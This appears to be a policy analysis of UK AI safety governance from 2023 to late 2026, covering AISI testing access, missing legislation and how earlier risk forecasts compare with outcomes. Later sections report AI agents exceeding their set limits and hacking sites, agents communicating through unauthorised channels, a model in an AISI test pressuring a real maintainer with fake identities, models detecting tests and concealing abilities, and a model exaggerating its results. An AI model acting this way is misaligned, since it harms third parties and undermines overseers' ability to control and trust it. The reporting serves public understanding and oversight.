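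The government first responded by pointing to the rest of AISI's work. A Cabinet Office spokesperson said the institute was still collaborating with Anthropic and had tested OpenAI's most powerful model, GPT-6 Astra, before its release the previous week, according to *UK PM acknowledges AI "risks" as Anthropic expert warns of catastrophe*, a Press Association story reprinted by AJ Bell.

On 24 September, Politico reported that the White House had asked OpenAI and Anthropic to keep new models from the UK AI Security Institute until American officials had tested them. Stan (2026), in *White House wants US review before UK AI Security Institute tests*, quoted an official's reason: "Because they're American companies". The stated aim was to secure American systems before partners saw the models. Anthropic appeared to be complying, and said it was working with the US government to widen access.

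The UK announced on 12 October that AISI would keep its early access, a reversal that Kanishka Narayan, the AI minister, had lobbied for. Stan (2026) reported in *UK to keep testing OpenAI and Anthropic models before release* that Narayan was "very confident" that AISI would be able to test the latest models, but would not promise that the arrangement was permanent, because the UK was "reliant on someone else's technology".

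### Whether AISI needs legal powers

The dispute revived an argument from 2023 about whether outside testing can work without legislation. In October, Taylor (2026) asked in *The UK's AI Security Institute* whether the institute was still fit for purpose as calls for regulation grew.

The voluntary system has achieved a good deal. Cavanaugh and Camilleri (2026), in *Britain’s AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act*, called AISI "highly effective" and credited it with finding dozens of vulnerabilities in models before release. Companies also show the institute how they develop their models and let it advise on safety decisions. A law could compel a company to hand over a model, but compelling it to be this open would be much harder, and a company that had become AISI's adversary might offer only the minimum. The UK is also in a weak position to make demands, because most leading developers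 are American or Chinese.

The case for statutory powers came in most detail from the Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee's *Guardrails for growth* (2026), a report by a cross-party committee of MPs published on 18 November. The MPs praised AISI's work but pointed out that it "is not a regulator". Voluntary cooperation, they wrote, does not guarantee access to new models, disclosure of incidents, or any action when the government and a company disagree about whether a model is safe. They identified ten gaps in the UK's arrangements, including:

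- no agreed definition of acceptable harm, and no risk thresholds
- no legal right of access to models
- no independent verification of companies' safety claims
- too little control over how companies train models and use them internally before release
- no duty to report incidents
- no power to restrict or halt deployment
- too little protection for whistleblowers.

A right of access might not have helped much in September. Anthropic was offering Mythos 5.1 only to American organisations, so a law that made testing a condition of release in the UK would not have applied to it. A broader law would have made the company choose between a British order and a White House request, and it would probably have sided with its own government. A British law also would not give AISI early access to Chinese models whose weights (the numbers that make a model work) anyone can download. The MPs noted that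 such models are hard to control once released.

Legislation could do more after a test. At present, if AISI finds a dangerous flaw, it can tell the developer and ministers, but neither AISI nor ministers have a specific power to stop the release. A duty to report incidents and a power to halt deployment would both have some effect on companies that want British customers, whoever had tested the model first. Narayan came close to conceding this in September, when he said that testing was "good but clearly insufficient" (Ahmed, 2026, *U.K.'s AI lead calls for countries to ‘harden and build defenses’*).

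Cavanaugh and Camilleri proposed making AISI less dependent on early access. It could help set the standards by which the national accreditation service would certify British companies that test AI, and lead research on verifying what developers and AI agents are doing. This would give the institute useful work even if Washington shut it out again. But it would not help the government find out what an unreleased American model could do, and that was the purpose Sunak gave for creating AISI.

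### Three years without a frontier AI law

Sunak did not legislate before he left office. In February 2024 his government accepted that every country would eventually need AI laws, but said it would wait until it understood the risks better. In the meantime, existing regulators would apply general principles, such as safety and transparency, in their own sectors.

Labour went further than Sunak in its manifesto for the July 2024 election, promising "binding regulation" for the handful of companies developing the most powerful models. After it won, Peter Kyle, who had told Sunak to back up his words with proposals, became technology secretary. In the King's Speech that month, which set out its programme, the new government promised to "seek to establish the appropriate legislation" but announced no bill. Ministers postponed the legislation in 2025, and Kyle then delayed it further by planning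 a wider bill that would also deal with copyright.

By October 2026 Narayan was arguing that the UK hardly needed an AI bill. He said the country had effectively banned superintelligence already, because it lacked the energy and data centres to build it and copyright law made it illegal to train a frontier language model there. Breese (2026), in *UK wants to lead the world on frontier AI safety*, reported that Narayan would not "do a bill for the sake of doing a bill".

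Copyright law is a poor substitute for a safety law. John Buyers, a lawyer at CMS, told Tech Policy Press that Narayan was "overstating the position", as Breese reported. A developer may train on material that it owns or has licensed, and one that copies without permission risks a lawsuit from the owners, but not usually a criminal charge. Copyright law also doesn't address safety, since a fully licensed model could still be unsafe. Above all, the models that worried people in 2026 came from abroad, and restricting training in Britain would not limit their use there.

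The government has a Cyber Security and Resilience Bill before Parliament. It would tighten the rules for essential services such as health, energy and water, extend them to data centres and managed IT providers, and require organisations to report serious attacks within 24 hours. These duties would fall on organisations that might be victims of AI-assisted attacks, and the bill would place no new duty on AI developers to prevent misuse of their models.

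Sunak's decision not to rush to regulate has lasted through both Conservative and Labour governments. His argument for it has weakened, because AISI has spent three years building the understanding he said had to come first. But neither he nor his successors said what evidence would justify a law, and the committee's complaint about missing risk thresholds is about much the same omission.

### The supercomputer

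Labour shelved the largest part of Sunak's computing plan within weeks of taking office. In August 2024 it withdrew £800 million for a supercomputer at the University of Edinburgh and £500 million for AI research computing, saying the Conservatives had never set aside the money. It revived the Edinburgh project in June 2025 with up to £750 million. Another part of the plan, the Isambard-AI supercomputer in Bristol, had been funded by Sunak's government and opened fully in July 2025.

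### Sunak's later work for AI companies

In October 2025 Sunak became a paid senior adviser to Anthropic, a company whose models his institute was set up to test, and took a similar role at Microsoft. Former ministers must seek advice on such jobs, and the Advisory Committee on Business Appointments' *Advice Letter* (2025) sets out the terms of the Anthropic appointment. Sunak said he would advise the company internally on economic and geopolitical trends, and would not lobby or advise on specific UK policies. He was not to lobby the government or initiate contact with it on Anthropic's behalf for two years after leaving office.

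The committee found no sign that Sunak had made decisions in office with the Anthropic job in mind. He had met the company only in group meetings, including one at Downing Street in May 2023, and it approached him after he stepped down as Leader of the Opposition. But the committee also noted that his policies "could be seen as beneficial" to such a company, and that his appointment might look like a way to buy influence while governments were still deciding how to regulate AI.

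In June 2026, the Commons register of interests listed Sunak's pay from Anthropic as £373,000 for about 70 hours' work over a year. The company paid him in 3,547 shares, which he recorded as donated to charity. The two-year restrictions expired in July 2026, before his agreement ended on 26 September, but MPs are always barred from paid lobbying. The donation removes most of his personal financial interest, but the connection is still relevant to anything he says about regulating AI companies.

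Sunak told the Advisory Committee on Business Appointments that the Bletchley summit and AISI were among the technology policies that formed a core part of his government's growth strategy. In 2023 he had presented them mainly as protection against danger, though he had also argued that safety would help the country enjoy AI's benefits.

### Burnham's statement of 30 November 2026

Andy Burnham, who became Prime Minister in July 2026, returned to loss of control three years after Sunak's speech. He was speaking to the Liaison Committee, a group of senior MPs who question the Prime Minister, and had just received a letter from AISI about the growing risks. He said the world was nearing a "tipping point" at which AI might improve itself with little or no human involvement. The Prime Minister's Office's *We need to draw a line in the sand* (2026) summarises his proposals for four international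 guardrails:

- **Control.** AI does what people want, and they can tell when it is going wrong and step in.
- **Transparency.** Developers tell governments and the public what they know about the risks, and report incidents quickly.
- **Independent verification.** Outside experts can check whether developers are managing the risks.
- **AI for good.** Developers build AI for purposes such as science and medicine and keep it away from people who would misuse it.

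Burnham wanted the G20 to agree a "Manchester Compact" on these lines during the UK's presidency in 2027. He would chair a new Cabinet committee on AI, and AISI would publish proposals for international standards before the next G20 meeting, in Miami. The recent Budget had provided another £500 million, but this was for cyber defences and protecting schools, hospitals and councils as well as testing frontier AI.

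Sunak had treated a complete loss of human control over AI as an unlikely extreme. Burnham described a closer but broader danger. He passed on AISI's view, which it held with great uncertainty, that without a change of direction AI's capabilities could grow faster than people's ability to monitor and control them. Such a widening gap is bound to be more likely than a complete loss of control, because it includes much less drastic outcomes. Neither man gave a probability, and both said they did not want to be alarmist. Narayan had told Ahmed in September that it took "quite significant and severe" leaps of logic to turn present risks into an existential one, so the government had not adopted the most pessimistic view.

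Sunak's and Burnham's remedies differ less than their language. Sunak offered testing and international discussion and postponed legislation. Burnham made more specific requests, including rapid incident reports and independent checks, but on 30 November he announced no British law that would require them. Several of his principles match gaps that the MPs had identified a fortnight earlier. *Today's AI debate with Andy Burnham* (Byrne, 2026) includes a transcript in which Liam Byrne, who chairs that committee, notes the similarity while questioning Burnham. Control "at every level" is the hardest principle to apply, because Burnham did not specify who would step in if a developer did not.

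An international agreement could reach developers that a British statute cannot, but only if the countries where they are based take part. In *How the UK should push for safer AI*, Krasodomski (2026) argued that the UK could lead the effort but needed the US and China to join. According to ABC News, Donald Trump wrote in September that the only guardrail AI needed was a "STRONG AND SMART" president. By late November, however, Burnham could call "guardrails" Trump's own phrase. Burnham also accepted that the world could not wait for the G20 leaders' summit in November 2027, according to The Straits Times' *Britain’s Burnham warns AI could outpace human control, calls for global action* (2026).

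Both prime ministers relied on the companies for warnings and access. Burnham had spoken to Dario Amodei and Demis Hassabis two days before his statement, and told MPs that people in the industry now thought intervention was necessary. He credited Sunak with founding AISI, which he called "a global asset", and suggested going further by placing independent experts inside the laboratories. Byrne replied that Anthropic had recently redacted much of an outside evaluator's evidence about how the company used AI to keep AI safe. Burnham's principles would discourage such secrecy, but for now he, like Sunak, was asking companies to be open.

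## How the risk predictions compare with what happened by late 2026

Three years without a catastrophe cannot show whether Sunak was right to warn of one, and they are only weak evidence that the danger was small. If the chance of losing control of AI had been 1% a year, the world would have had a 97% chance of getting through three years safely. At 10% a year, the chance would still have been 73%.

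Two other parts of the 2023 papers can be checked against later evidence. Annex B, the assessment that drew partly on intelligence, forecast what would happen by 2025. In Annex A, GO-Science listed five capabilities that would make an existential threat more likely, and researchers have since measured several of them.

### Annex B's forecasts to the end of 2025

The verdicts below read "by 2025" as the end of that year. The forecast about online content has a later date, 2026.

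| Forecast | What happened | Verdict |
|---|---|---|
| Progress is unlikely to slow | AI models took on much longer and harder tasks | Borne out |
| Larger, better language models are almost certain | Several companies released them | Borne out |
| Open models are highly unlikely to overtake the best commercial ones | They stayed some months behind | Borne out |
| Less skilled attackers will almost certainly manage attacks that were previously beyond them | A criminal with little skill sold ransomware built with AI | Borne out |
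| AI is highly likely to make existing crimes more frequent and sophisticated | AI-made child abuse videos multiplied, and criminals used AI for extortion | Borne out |
| AI is unlikely to fully automate hacking | AI did most of the work in an espionage campaign | Borne out if "fully" is literal, otherwise wrong |
| Criminals are "less likely" to create novel malware with AI | New kinds appeared, some of them experimental | Too vague to score |
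| Physical supplies will almost certainly remain an obstacle to sophisticated attacks | No known attack showed otherwise | Borne out, but hard to get wrong |
| AI-made media "could" be a large proportion of online content by 2026 | AI wrote about half of new articles in one sample | Too vague to score |
| Unforeseen threats will almost certainly emerge | Almost any surprise would count | Too vague to score |

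The evidence on the pace of progress comes mainly from the *Frontier AI Trends Report*, which the AI Security Institute (AISI) published in December 2025 after two years of tests on more than 30 advanced systems. Models completed just over 10% of apprentice-level cyber tasks in early 2024 and half by late 2025. In 2025 AISI also tested the first model that could complete tasks typically requiring more than ten years' experience.

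Open models came closer to commercial ones but did not overtake them. The AI Security Institute used outside data to put the gap at four to eight months. On cyber tasks, it measured a gap of six to ten months through most of 2025. The forecast that commercial models would be ahead was correct, but a lead this short limits what a company can achieve by putting safeguards on its own model, because within a year someone else may publish a model of similar ability that anyone can download and modify.

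The forecasts on crime were also largely right. The Internet Watch Foundation, a British charity that tracks child abuse images, confirmed 1,286 AI-made abuse videos in the first half of 2025, compared with two in the same period of 2024. In August 2025 Anthropic reported that one criminal had used its Claude model to extort at least 17 organisations. Another was selling ransomware built with Claude, and apparently could not have written it without help. These cases do not show how much AI increased crime overall, and police figures rarely record whether an offender used it.

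In November 2025, Google's security researchers described malicious programs that query a language model while they run. Russian state hackers had used one against Ukraine, and another was still experimental. Whether this contradicts Annex B depends on whether "novel" means newly written or new in kind, and whether state hackers count as criminals. Even with an agreed definition, the forecast could not be scored, because "less likely" is not a term on the probability yardstick.

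The forecast that supplies would remain an obstacle to physical attacks was a safe one, because it would hold even if they became a much smaller obstacle. AI did reduce another obstacle, the need for expertise. The AI Security Institute asked people without a scientific background to write a laboratory protocol in virology. Those with a frontier model had 4.7 times the odds of producing a feasible protocol compared with those who had only the internet (the plausible range was 2.8 to 7.9). The discussion paper had left open whether chatbots helped more than a web search. This study suggests that they now do, at least for written plans, though carrying out a plan still requires materials, equipment and practical skill.

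The marketing firm Graphite ran an AI detector on 65,000 English-language online articles and estimated in 2025 that AI had written about half of new articles since late 2024. Detectors make mistakes, though, and articles are only a small part of what people see online. Annex B also described watermarks and similar markers of AI content as unreliable. The second update to the *International AI Safety Report*, published in November 2025, found that better tools existed but that companies used them inconsistently.

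### Whether AI "fully automated" hacking

Sunak's forecast about cyber-attacks is one of the most important and the hardest to judge. In November 2025 Anthropic published *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign*, which describes a group that Anthropic believed was sponsored by the Chinese state. The group used Claude to attack about 30 organisations and broke into a small number of them. Anthropic estimated that AI did 80–90% of the work and that people made perhaps four to six important decisions in each campaign. Claude also exaggerated its successes and sometimes invented login details, so its results needed checking.

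One way to score a forecast is to take the difference between the stated probability and the outcome, counting 1 if the event happened and 0 if it did not, and then square it. A lower score is better. The calculation here is original and does not come from the government. It takes "unlikely" as 30%, the middle of the official range:

- If AI did not fully automate hacking, the error is (0.30 − 0)² = 0.09.
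- If it did, the error is (0.30 − 1)² = 0.49.

Someone who knew nothing and answered 50% would score 0.25 in either case, so whether the analysts did better or worse than that depends on what "fully automate" means.

The forecast was right if "fully" automated means that no person takes part after ordering the attack, because the group's operators still made decisions and Claude's errors needed correcting. It was wrong if the phrase means that AI does nearly all the technical work in a real attack. The first reading is fairer because it is the literal meaning of "fully", the word the analysts chose. But much of the danger arrives before full automation, because a hacker who makes five decisions and leaves the rest to software can attack far more targets than one who does everything by hand. A reader who relied on the forecast could have been unprepared for that.

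A single outcome also cannot show whether the analysts chose the right probability. Even a clear case of full automation would not have proved them careless, because events with a 30% chance still happen fairly often.

### Hacking after the deadline

The forecast would have been much riskier with a deadline one year later. AISI measures the length of a cyber task by how long a human expert would need to complete it. Its Trends Report found that the length of task models could complete with a 50% success rate was doubling roughly every eight months. By February 2026 the doubling time had fallen to under five months, and the strongest models released since then were improving faster still, according to Woollacott (2026), in *AI could soon operate without human control, Burnham warns*. Task length grows nearly threefold in a year if it doubles every eight months, and more than fivefold if it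 doubles every five.

Ministers changed their advice accordingly. In April 2026, Kendall and Jarvis told companies in their *Open Letter to Businesses on AI Cyber Threats* that new models were becoming able to find weaknesses in software and write the code to exploit them, which had previously required rare expertise. That month Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, which it said could do this work better than all but the most skilled people, according to the Federation of American Scientists' *From 3,700 Applicants We Announce the 2026 AI Safety Fellows*.

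In July, several OpenAI agents hacked Hugging Face, a platform that hosts AI models and data, during a test. The hack came closer to full automation than the espionage campaign had, because the agents went beyond the limits that people had set for them. Chi Onwurah, who chairs the Commons science committee, asked ministers about the hack in a letter dated 4 September (House of Commons, *AI safety and ARIA governance*, 2026).

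In November a cyberattack forced the Department for Work and Pensions to take some services offline. Burnham said its speed and nature suggested that the attackers had used AI tools, though investigators had not yet identified them. According to Byrne's transcript, he also told MPs that the National Cyber Security Centre had received more reports of AI-assisted attacks that month than in the previous six months combined. Greater awareness may explain part of the increase. Attackers can also use AI tools without automating the attack, so neither the November attack nor the rise in reports settles the argument over "fully automate".

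The AI Security Institute found that two recent open models, GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro, performed about as well on cyber tasks as closed models released four to seven months earlier.

### Annex A's five warning signs

In 2023 there was no agreed way to measure the five capabilities on GO-Science's list. AISI has since built tests for some of them, but the best evidence for others comes from accidents or from the companies' own records.

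**Autonomy** has the best measurements. AISI gave models well-defined software tasks, asked experts to estimate how long each would take a person, and normally ran every model ten times on each task. In late 2023 the best models completed fewer than 5% of the tasks that would take a person at least an hour. By mid-2025 they completed more than 40%. These figures may exaggerate how useful the models were, because real work often has vaguer goals than a test. AISI acknowledged that they may also understate what the models could do. In late 2024, for instance, building better software around the same kind of model could raise success on a public programming test by almost 40%.

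**Evading shutdown or oversight** has become easier for AI models in some respects. Their success rate on AISI's simplified self-replication tests rose from 5% in 2023 to 60% in 2025, though by then AISI had seen no evidence of models spontaneously trying to self-replicate.

**Cooperation with other AI systems** is harder to judge, because the clearest evidence is two incidents rather than an experiment. The OpenAI agents in the Hugging Face case communicated through a message board that nobody had authorised. *Congress goes quiet as AI safety concerns mount* (Irwin, 2026) reports that OpenAI agents had also hacked a German website in May 2026 and used it to exchange messages. These agents all came from one company, and two incidents can't show how often this happens. But they do show that agents can work together in ways their developer did not plan, which was still hypothetical for the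 experts of 2023.

Situational awareness includes a model's ability to recognise that it is being tested. The second full International AI Safety Report, published in February 2026, concluded that existing safeguards were insufficient, partly because models can tell when they are being tested and can conceal their abilities, according to the Chicago Policy Review's *AI mishaps are warning signs we can't ignore*. Anthropic released Claude Opus 4.6 later that week, and an outside evaluator did not think it could learn much about whether the model was aligned. *UK Warns AI Is Outpacing Human Oversight* (Faisal, 2026) reports that when AISI tested OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra, the model indicated in 85% of runs that it suspected a test.

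If a model suspects in nearly every run that it is being tested, evaluators have few examples of how it behaves without that suspicion. GO-Science had anticipated this weakness in testing. The suspicion does not necessarily mean that the model behaves worse outside tests.

**Self-improvement** has changed most since 2023. Faisal reported two company figures that AISI's directors had cited. Anthropic calculated that AI led 26% of its research and development in August 2026, up from under 1% in February. OpenAI valued its research agents' work in September at about twice what it paid its human researchers, excluding shares. OpenAI's figure is the price of the AI its staff used, rather than a share of the work like Anthropic's, so it could rise without an equal rise in discoveries. Neither figure amounts to recursive self-improvement, because people still directed the research. But both companies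 had given AI a substantial part in building its successors, which was still a prediction in 2023.

### The test that went wrong in July 2026

The discussion paper said active loss of control would require a system with both the necessary capabilities and a disposition to act against people's wishes. Up to 2025, most evidence of such a disposition came from laboratory exercises in which no outsider could be harmed.

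In July 2026, during a test run by AISI, Anthropic's model Claude Mythos 5 submitted malicious code to a real software project outside the test and used several fake identities to pressure the project's maintainer. AISI had connected the model to the internet and switched off its safeguards against hacking. According to AISI, the episode did no harm.

AISI's researchers then ran the scenario again with variations and published *Investigating alignment failures in AISI’s incident* in October. In some runs they told the model that the maintainer was a real person with no part in the exercise, but it attacked just as often. When asked separately about such an attack, the model often described it as harmful, so ignorance is a poor explanation of what it did. Its ability to identify the harm did not reliably affect its actions while it was pursuing a task.

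Newer Claude models attacked less, perhaps because Anthropic had improved them. But they also stated more often that the situation was a test, so they may just have been better at recognizing one. The safeguards were off, so the experiment cannot show how often the model would do this for ordinary customers. It is still stronger evidence of misalignment than the discussion paper's examples of faulty medical software, because the model deceived a real person to complete its task.

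### Which 2030 scenarios look closer

"AI Disappoints" now looks the least likely of GO-Science's five scenarios, because the measured pace of progress has been rapid.

"Advanced AI on a Knife Edge", in which evaluators cannot tell whether an apparent AGI is deceiving them, looks much closer to reality. There are still no internationally agreed checks, but evaluators already face models that recognise when they are being tested. Parts of "Unpredictable Advanced AI" have also come true early, including highly autonomous agents and serious accidents. GO-Science expected open-source developers to release those agents, but the best-known accidents of 2026 involved models from OpenAI and Anthropic. Open models are only months behind, so this difference may not last.

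The "Wild West" scenario correctly predicted the spread of fraud and other misuse but assumed only moderately capable systems. "AI Disrupts the Workforce" combined capable but narrow systems with the highest possible score for safety. That combination now looks further off, because the leading models are general and their developers cannot yet show that they are safe. The scenario's prediction of rising unemployment could still come true even if the rest of it does not.

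### AISI's letter of 29 November 2026

*Letter to Prime Minister Andy Burnham from AI Security Institute* (de Zoete and Burnikell, 2026), written by AISI's director and its director of research, argued that control of AI might become harder. Companies were using AI to build their next models, and there was evidence that this was speeding up development. No known method could ensure that a model consistently did what its developers intended, and no reliable evidence showed that current safety techniques would work on much more capable systems. AI might therefore take over more of its own development while people became less able to monitor it.

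Their main judgement, which Burnham repeated to MPs, was that AI could outgrow people's ability to control it if nothing changed. They wrote that they "remain highly uncertain" about this, according to Self (2026), in *Burnham*. They added that clear evidence of a sharp acceleration might appear only after it had begun.

Some reports made the letter sound more certain than it was. The Straits Times credited the letter with the claim that recursive self-improvement "has come a lot closer in recent months", but Byrne's transcript shows that these were Burnham's own words, spoken between two quotations from the letter. In the first, AISI's directors wrote that it was highly uncertain how far the use of AI to build AI would go, and whether AI would ever do this without people.

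Sunak's "most unlikely" was a statement about probability, whereas AISI's directors used "highly uncertain" to describe their confidence in a judgement about something less drastic. A person can be highly uncertain about an event with a 5% chance or a 60% chance, so the directors' letter cannot be placed on the probability yardstick. Their judgement also applies only if nothing changes, and a government that acted on the warning might prevent the outcome.

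Arvind Narayanan, who commented on the discussion paper in 2023, and Sayash Kapoor have made perhaps the best-developed case against this kind of alarm. In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), they argued that AI systems that do well in tests do not quickly gain power in the world, because organisations adopt new technology slowly. They also argued that people can control AI without first solving alignment, with ordinary precautions such as audits, restricted access and systems that fail safely. A sceptic can add that more AI labour need not speed up progress to the same degree if researchers must still wait for computing power and experimental results.

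The point about slow adoption applies better to hospitals and banks than to AI companies. By Anthropic's figures, the share of its research led by AI rose from under 1% to 26% in six months. Criminals can also adopt AI without a slow purchasing process. The argument for ordinary precautions is stronger. Restricting what a model can reach works even if nobody can predict what the model will do, and AISI's July test got out partly because AISI had left it connected to the internet. But such restrictions have to hold against the model as well as against outsiders, and OpenAI's did not in the Hugging Face case.
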